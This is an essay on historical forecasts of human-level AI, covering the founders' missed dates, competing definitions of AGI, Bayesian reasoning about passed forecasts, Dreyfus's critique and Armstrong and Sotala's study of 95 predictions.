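# Missed Forecasts of Human-Level AI and What They Say About Its Eventual Arrival

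## The argument from missed dates and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all human intellectual work about as well as people do. Many writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have put dates on its arrival since the 1950s. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that most of the problem would be solved within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) consulted the original texts of both forecasts in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk.

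Those dates passed, and people keep predicting new ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

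### Three conclusions from one record

Critics often speak of the lesson of the missed dates as if there were only one. They draw at least three.

The boldest conclusion drawn from missed dates is that human-level AI will never come. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, the science writer John Horgan recalls that in 1984 he edited an article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When Horgan asked him years later how the predictions had held up, Hayes-Roth conceded that AI had fallen short. Horgan holds that machines will never equal human intelligence. He calls this "my guess, and my hope", and he bases it at least as much on the mystery of the mind as on the failed predictions.

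A more cautious conclusion is that human-level AI is not near, though it may eventually arrive. Fudzilla reports that Melanie Mitchell, who has worked in AI for decades, has seen earlier predictions of its imminent arrival fail and is certain that the latest will too. Muehlhauser had often encountered the general argument that today's projections are probably too optimistic because the field has over-hyped itself before, and he wanted to check it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites the field's past disappointments, including the self-driving cars that experts promised in 1958 and again in 2016. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Martin Ford, in an interview carried by Luckbox, that AGI is achievable. When asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving, he guessed 2200.

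Others conclude that people should ignore the forecasts, and Brooks has argued for this as well. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he cited a study of 95 predictions which found that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, and he inferred that "no one knows, they just guess". The finding came from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012), and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) later put it in doubt because of errors in the analysis. Freethink's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future* reaches the same conclusion by collecting misses in both directions. Twelve years before the Moon landing, one writer confidently declared that a manned voyage there would never occur, while in 1966 *Time* reported that 82 scientists agreed there would be a permanent lunar base well before 2000.

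Some sources draw a milder version of this last conclusion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming" and concludes only that uncertainty about timelines is reasonable. David Friedman, in Cato Unbound (2018), allows that the decisive program could come next week, next century or never.

The three conclusions support one another less than their defenders sometimes assume. Brooks dismisses all the dates as guesses, but in the same article he estimates that the work will take "most likely, centuries". If nobody can tell when human-level AI will come, nobody can tell that it is centuries off. Forecasters have also predicted dates that were too late. Friedman notes that before AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, the consensus in the field was that such a program was at least five to ten years away.

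### What counts as human-level AI

Whether a date passed "without human-level AI" depends on what counts as human-level. There is no standard human to measure against. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreement on which tasks to compare or how to combine the results.

Surveys of experts usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but define it differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues, in larger surveys, asked about machines that outperform humans at every task. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the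 RAND Corporation, collects these and several other definitions (language models drafted most of the prose and the researchers checked it). Demis Hassabis has a demanding standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity.

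The predicted dates depend heavily on the definition chosen, and some forecasts give none. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but does not define the term. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) centres his critique on this omission.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) | Sarma and colleagues |
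| Full automation of labor, same survey | The capability, plus its deployment across the economy | 2116 (median) | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI, forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | The site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | about 2033 (median) | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI better than top-tenth experts across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) | Lee |
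| AGI, *State of AI Report 2026* | No definition | 2027 | Lee |

The first two rows are 69 years apart, though both come from the same survey. Part of that gap is the difference between a machine that exists in a laboratory and one that has taken over the work. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

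A change of definition can also turn a missed forecast into a correct one, even when the AI systems being judged are the same. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year for AGI, a forecast quoted in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016). In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in an essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that this view treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so the early language models were general even though they were not very good. By that definition AGI arrived two years before Legg's date. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind framework that Legg co-authored, places frontier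 language models on its first level, "Emerging AGI". The level that fits most earlier uses of the term is "Competent AGI", and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reported in June 2026 that no public system had reached it. By that definition Legg's forecast missed.

Definitions can become looser as well as stricter. Musser recalls that after programs won at chess and Go, the field changed its definition so that machines still fell short. Companies now have reasons to loosen the definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the firms that sell the models, and that these firms tend to include features of their own products in the definitions. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a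 test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists.

### What a forecast commits its author to

Many forecasters give a single year and no probability. AI Impacts points out that this may be the year by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is more likely than not, or the year by which it seems almost certain. The two can be decades apart. To compare their 95 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala had to assign each a "median AI" date, and they admit that forecasters may disagree with the conclusions drawn from their words.

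A median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, is more exact. A full probability distribution goes further by assigning a probability to each year, and to "never" if the forecaster thinks that possible.

Legg's forecast can be summarized by three different dates. He gave a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail into the future, with its peak (the mode) at 2025 and its mean at 2028. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, when he wrote, those two values put the median near 2027 and only a little over a third of the probability before the peak. His forecast therefore implied that AGI would probably arrive after 2025, the year he thought most likely. Someone who recorded it as "Legg: 2025" and later marked it wrong would be scoring a claim he didn't make.

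The same goes for a 50% date that passes. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some year also gives a 50% chance that the year will pass without it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that a date given at 50% confidence is about as likely to be too early as too late. Of the expert milestone forecasts it checked, six were too early and six too late, which is what sound medians should produce. A long run of passed medians would be evidence against a forecaster, because someone with sound medians on ten unrelated questions would see all ten dates pass too soon only about once in a thousand times. Passed medians for human-level AI don't accumulate as evidence in this way, because they all concern one event, and if it comes late, all the early medians fail together.

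### How much a miss should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It starts from a prior, the probability of a claim before some piece of evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, where "3 to 1" means three chances for the claim against one chance against it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the claim's odds unchanged. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the evidence counts against the claim.

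Suppose a woman reaches a bus stop late in the evening, unsure whether the service has ended. In her experience, a bus comes within the hour on 6 of 8 such evenings, arriving in a different ten-minute stretch on each of the 6, and no bus comes on the other 2. Her prior odds on a bus are therefore 6 to 2, or 3 to 1. Half an hour passes without a bus. The probability of this was 1/2 if the bus is running and 1 if the service has ended, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and her odds fall to 3 to 2. Counting evenings gives the same answer, since 3 of the 6 evenings with a bus and both evenings without one are still possible.

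She may care more about the next ten minutes than about the whole night. An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next period of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. The bus's hazard rate was 1 in 8 when she arrived. After the empty half-hour it is 1 in 5, because the bus comes in the next ten minutes on one of the five evenings still possible. For human-level AI, the period is usually a year.

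Each of the three conclusions concerns a different one of these quantities. "Never" means that the posterior for eventual arrival should be close to zero. "Not near" means that the hazard rate is low over the coming decades. A chance of under 1% between 2023 and 2043, for example, averages less than 1 in 2,000 a year. "Ignore the forecasts" means that a forecast has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because forecasters would name much the same dates whether human-level AI was close or far away. AI Impacts found some weak evidence for this, since older predictions (apart from the very old) are spread over the future much as newer ones are, but it still guessed that the forecasts could be fairly informative.

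The best-known reply to the argument from missed dates comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) writes that past overprediction does not imply that AI is impossible or will never be developed. The technical difficulties proved greater than the pioneers foresaw, but in his view this leaves open how great they are and how far there is still to go. A defender of the "never" conclusion can grant this logical point, since evidence may weigh heavily against a claim without refuting it. The fuller reply is that a missed date is stronger evidence against the date and the method behind it than against human-level AI ever arriving.

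A man at the bus stop checks the timetable on his phone and says the bus will come within ten minutes. When it doesn't, his claim is false, but the waiting woman's probability that a bus will come that night falls only from 6 in 8 to 5 in 7, or from 75% to about 71%. The miss also counts against his timetable, and more so the more confident he was. If he had given the bus a 90% chance of coming in those ten minutes and another passenger with a different timetable had given it 50%, the bus's failure to come was five times as probable on the second passenger's forecast as on his.

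But she had eight earlier evenings to count, and nobody has a comparable record for human-level AI. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how long people should have expected to wait for human-level AI if it can be built at all.

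## What AI researchers predicted from the 1950s to the 1980s

The founders of AI were among the first to estimate how long human-level AI would take, and several expected it within a generation. Critics still quote their predictions, often without the surrounding text. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser concluded that the founders were too optimistic, but that people commonly exaggerate how much they promised.

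### The founders' forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts by Simon, Minsky, the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, and John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. Deadlines given as a number of years run from the year of the forecast.

| Forecast | What he predicted | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A digital computer as "the world's chess champion" within ten years | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
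| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 | Had not happened |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that redesign themselves and take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
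| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | "Five to 500 years" | 1982 to 2477 | Open |

Simon made the chess prediction on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had developed the content with Allen Newell, his partner on some of the first problem-solving programs, and the printed version appeared under both names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date for this. He set the ten-year deadline for four narrower predictions, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus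 reproduced in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He predicted that a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late. According to the entry *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* in AGIRecord, an online log of AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 played well below master level, and no program took the title until Deep Blue in 1997. Progress toward the predicted theorem was also smaller than it sounded. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority in the field, praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked into the claim and found that the theorem was the elementary one that an isosceles triangle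 has two equal angles. Historians credit the proof to Pappus, around AD 300.

Critics quote Simon's 1960 forecast more than any other. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI, because the passage around it concerns comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. Simon expected people to keep jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He expected them to be "somewhat less involved" in an organization's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

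This passage softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. Comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Suppose a machine does office work a hundred times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast. A firm with few machines will put them in the office and leave the digging to people. Simon also separated what machines would be able to do from what they would be used for, opening one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". On this reading, he did claim that machines would be able to do any human job by 1980, and he was wrong. Muehlhauser's doubt still has some merit, since "somewhat less involved" is a mild forecast for a world in which machines can do every job.

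Good gave four forecasts in eleven years, and his dates moved further away. In 1962 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in sixteen years, and in 1970 he expected one in twenty-four. His forecasts alone don't show that forecasters in general behave this way. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and he expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion" as machines designed better machines. All his dates have passed, but part of his 1959 statement is still open. He thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that someone would build the artificial brain within a hundred years, by 2059, and his twenty-year estimate applied only if that happened.

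Minsky's second forecast was stronger than his first. In 1961, aged 33, he said only that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime, and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, and this forecast clearly missed.

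### The *Life* quotation and McCarthy's range

One famous early forecast may have been made up. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

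Minsky denied having said it. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky issued a letter denouncing the article, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach while he researched the piece, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser, who collected this testimony, also found errors in the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

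The witnesses had reputations to protect, and Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy of Minsky's rebuttal still existed. But three years earlier, Minsky had given an estimate of a generation under his own name. An article with this many mistakes is poor evidence that he had since shortened it to a few years, so it makes sense to leave the quotation out of any count of failed forecasts.

In the same interview, Minsky recalled that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. The earliest remark of this kind that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he expected it to take five to 500 years. A forecast this wide is very hard to get wrong. It may also reflect disappointment. The roboticist Hans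 Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford project with the "then-plausible goal" of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had proved harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

### What the rest of the field expected

Most early publications on AI gave no date for human-level machines. Muehlhauser suggests that many researchers may have doubted rapid progress but had less reason than the optimists to write about it. If so, the surviving forecasts make the field look more confident than it was.

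Some eminent researchers doubted that human-level AI was near. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began in earnest. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He noted that the largest simulated networks of nerve cells contained a few thousand cells, while he put the brain's total at about ten billion, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion artificial ones. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that this period might last ten years or 500.

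The optimists also failed to persuade outsiders. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on computers as they were then. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then said that with more memory the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 Samsung phone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.) Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

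In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the earliest known survey of experts, which dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of the respondents, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50, and 42% said more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding).

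About 59% of the respondents named a period that ended without human-level AI, at least as most people define it. The shortest periods ended in 1992 and the middle ones in 2022. The median respondent is among the 59%, because the halfway point falls in the 20-to-50-year group. The 42% who expected a longer wait have not been proved wrong yet. Someone who accepts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI had already arrived might call the middle answers a near miss, but the 27% who gave the shortest answers would still be wrong by decades.

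Only about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines as soon as Simon had in 1960. By 1972 the first disappointments had set in, so a survey taken in 1960 might have had different results. The respondents also seem to have given no confidence levels, so someone almost certain of 1990 counts the same as someone who was only guessing. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question from before 2005.

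### Why the early dates came too soon

Some of the optimism came from treating chess as a model of human thought. Edward Feigenbaum, an early AI researcher, and McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour, and that the principles they found would apply to everything else. The two noted that those scientists might have paid attention to all the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional. Many also thought that science would discover how people think within years, which would have given programmers a design to copy.

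Chess was hard for programs because the number of lines of play multiplies with each move they look ahead, a problem that had not been apparent in simpler games. A program looks ahead by following each possible move, each reply to it, and so on. If every position offers thirty moves, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) means following 810,000 lines of play, and eight ahead means about 656 billion. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move. They hoped to bring programs closer to that number with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which lines to ignore.

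Dreyfus found a problem for the programs in Newell and Simon's records of people thinking aloud. One chess player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then started to calculate. The programs could imitate the calculating, but they had no equivalent of noticing an undefended piece. In October 1960, a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.

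Simon's prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion eventually came true, but the broader hope that computer chess would lead to general intelligence did not. Frederick Hayes-Roth, whose 1984 forecast about expert professions had failed, gave Horgan a reason in 1998. Horgan reports in Scientific American that, according to Hayes-Roth, an algorithm for a specialized task such as chess cannot easily be adapted to other purposes.

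Researchers also took success on simple problems as a first step toward a practical, intelligent machine. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, called this assumption the "first-step fallacy." In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give machines the power to prove important theorems and compose serious music.

Machine translation shows where such extrapolation goes wrong. By 1954 a researcher had produced a mechanical dictionary, which converted a text item by item, and many in the field felt that a working translator would soon follow. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who reviewed the work, said they were misled because researchers had solved many problems quickly. Those were the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Choosing the right word, for instance, often depends on what the rest of the passage means.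 Dreyfus estimated that five government agencies spent about $16 million on the work over ten years. In 1966 an official committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

Shorter-term forecasts also failed. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a geometry program, said in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963. In 1957 another researcher expected a machine that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. Bar-Hillel quoted this failed prediction in 1959 and relayed a more modest estimate of five years for a reliable reader, which also proved too optimistic.

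By Bayes' rule, early success on the easy cases should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the remaining wait, because that success was about as likely whether the hard cases would take twenty years or two hundred. Dreyfus joked that if progress meant movement toward the ultimate goal, as the field defined it, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the Moon. Evidence about the hard cases themselves would have been more useful, and in the 1960s most of it was discouraging.

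### Dreyfus's critique and its critics

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon were developing AI programs. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate that work. He concluded that the programs solved specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence.

Dreyfus reviewed four areas: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found early success and then a stall, while pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. He thought the programs struggled because they lacked abilities that people rely on. People use information at the edge of their attention, as one chess player did when an undefended piece caught his eye. They can also see which features of a problem matter, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon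 had to sort a logic program's twelve operations into "essential" and "inessential" themselves. Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. A chess player can treat "danger" as precisely as a position requires, but a programmer has to define it in advance, and a full definition would have to cover much of the rest of the game.

From this Dreyfus predicted that programs would do well at tasks in which meaning and context play no part, such as looking up words, and at problems with rules simple enough to compute, such as tic-tac-toe or elementary logic. They would make only limited progress in games too large to search fully, such as chess, and would fail entirely at everyday uses of intelligence, such as solving riddles or translating ordinary language in context. He thought programs were near the limit of what they could do and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. He compared researchers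 to alchemists who, having distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. For the near future he recommended that people and computers work together, each doing what they did best.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote the sharpest reply to Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that Dreyfus relied on old experiments and mistook the field's shift from quick demonstrations to detailed technical problems for stagnation. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, but a program beat him while the paper was in press. More generally, Papert objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm would work. He also criticized Dreyfus for judging all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking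 what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

Later assessments give Dreyfus more credit. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, made his paper one of five case studies. In an online version of the case study, *AI prediction case study 2*, they credit him with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade and how much trouble computers would have with ambiguity. They call these predictions "astoundingly prescient" for an outsider with no background in AI. They think he went wrong by pushing his claims to extremes, because digital computers have since won at chess and produced usable translations. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original paper he judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons.

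How badly the rest of Dreyfus's argument failed depends on whether he was attacking digital computers in general or only the programming methods of the time. Muehlhauser reads his claims about what a "digital computer" cannot do as claims about those methods, in which people wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, an article in *AI & Society*, likewise describes him as doubting that "conventional methods" could produce human-like intelligence. The original text only partly supports this reading, because Dreyfus also contended that machines with human flexibility "could not be digital computers". He was following Shannon, who had suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which no single component has a simple, describable job. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital computers. Dreyfus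 was right about the methods of 1965, but other methods had yet to be tried.

It is harder to judge whether a careful observer at the time would have sided with Dreyfus. Muehlhauser guesses that after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly of optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits that he cannot know, because nobody can now read Dreyfus's 1965 paper without knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

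### Funding cuts and the boom in expert systems

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which used it as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Around the same time DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its AI funding. Some historians date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and expectations, from 1973. Others disagree, including the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up.

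Histories of AI agree more about researchers' expectations than about funding. By the early to mid-1970s, if not before, most researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) describes how, after the first programs, Newell turned increasingly to the limitations that kept them from developing into a general theory of the mind. Muehlhauser places the peak of hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, and found few experts after that who discussed it as a medium-term possibility.

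The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. These programs apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, and some of them made money. One that configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Hayes-Roth's 1984 prediction, made during this boom, was a bold claim about particular professions, so its failure counts more directly against forecasts of automation than against forecasts of human-level AI.

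Muehlhauser calls the evidence on this point mixed. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", and the 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine machine intelligence. But most of the article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work, and it quoted the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who worried that "romantic expectations" would lead to great disappointment, "as happened before".

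The phrase "AI winter" came from researchers who remembered the earlier failures. Drew McDermott used it in 1984, near the height of the boom, when he opened a panel discussion by urging colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent one. Published dates for human-level AI had meanwhile become rare. A later search found only three forecasts from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men had estimated the human brain's computing power and worked out when computers would reach it.

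## Whether human-level AI is always predicted twenty years ahead

A common joke is that human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be. It combines the claim that forecasters name dates about twenty years off with the claim that the date moves back a year for every year that passes. Either can be true without the other. If everyone had said "2045" since 1980, the date would have gone from 65 years away to about twenty without ever moving. A forecast that was always "fifty years away" would have moved back every year without ever being twenty years off.

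### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

The best-known test of the joke is the 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

The forecasts took different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecast gave a range, he used the midpoint. If it gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. Some forecasts were for AI weaker or stronger than human level. He left those dates unchanged because the list had about as many of one as of the other. A phrase such as "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline, so it required a judgement. If the forecast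 was made in 2000, a range would give 2015 and a deadline would give 2030.

Of the 62 forecasts that the study attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The forecasts do cluster in this ten-year band, though Armstrong and Sotala called that weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Nearly two thirds of all the forecasts lay outside the band, so human-level AI is far from always predicted twenty years ahead. Experts often differed from one another by fifty years, and seven forecasts gave dates after 2100.

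One popular explanation for the cluster is that predicting human-level AI in twenty years is convenient for researchers. They can claim to be working on something that will soon matter, and they will probably have retired before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. The data cannot confirm this motive. AI Impacts also saw weak signs of a preference for dates around twenty years ahead, but found little evidence that a bias was the cause.

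Armstrong and Sotala also found that the waits predicted in the 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled those in the rest of the collection. They inferred that recent forecasts might suffer from the same errors as the old ones. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1995 for 2040 could not be among the failures, however bad it was. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to be the older ones with shorter waits.

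The study also tested another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Minsky's remark in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime" is the kind of forecast it describes. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law did not hold.

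A later check supports the conclusion that people don't tend to predict AI for the end of their lives. If they did, a 30-year-old might predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old twenty, so age and predicted wait would be strongly correlated. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, the correlation is -0.017, or practically zero.

### The misread column

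The study's most damaging finding was that the experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect this, since experts tend to judge well when they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI can do neither. Rodney Brooks relied on the finding when he dismissed all the dates as guesses.

The finding was a mistake, because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column headed "expert authority" as a list of the experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column was one of eight that recorded how each person had arrived at the forecast, alongside others such as "outside view", "causal model" and "philosophical argument". It seems to have marked forecasts in which an expert relied on intuition and gave no further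 reasons, or a non-expert relied on the judgement of experts.

The numbers fit this explanation exactly. The column marked 62 forecasts and left 33 unmarked, which matches the numbers of experts and non-experts the paper reported. Sotala suggested that this must have happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

As a result, an AI researcher who argued from a model counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Good, Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, did not. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, with another thirty doubtful for other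 reasons, so the column overlapped with expertise. But she did not think the overlap was close enough to conclude much about experts from the result.

The data do support a different conclusion, that forecasts without stated reasons look much like those with them. Grace doubted that this was surprising. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

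Nobody repeated the original analysis with a proper list of experts before Grace published her correction. But AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters into four groups by their work, and Armstrong used these groups for a new breakdown. One group, "AGI researchers", works specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
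| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

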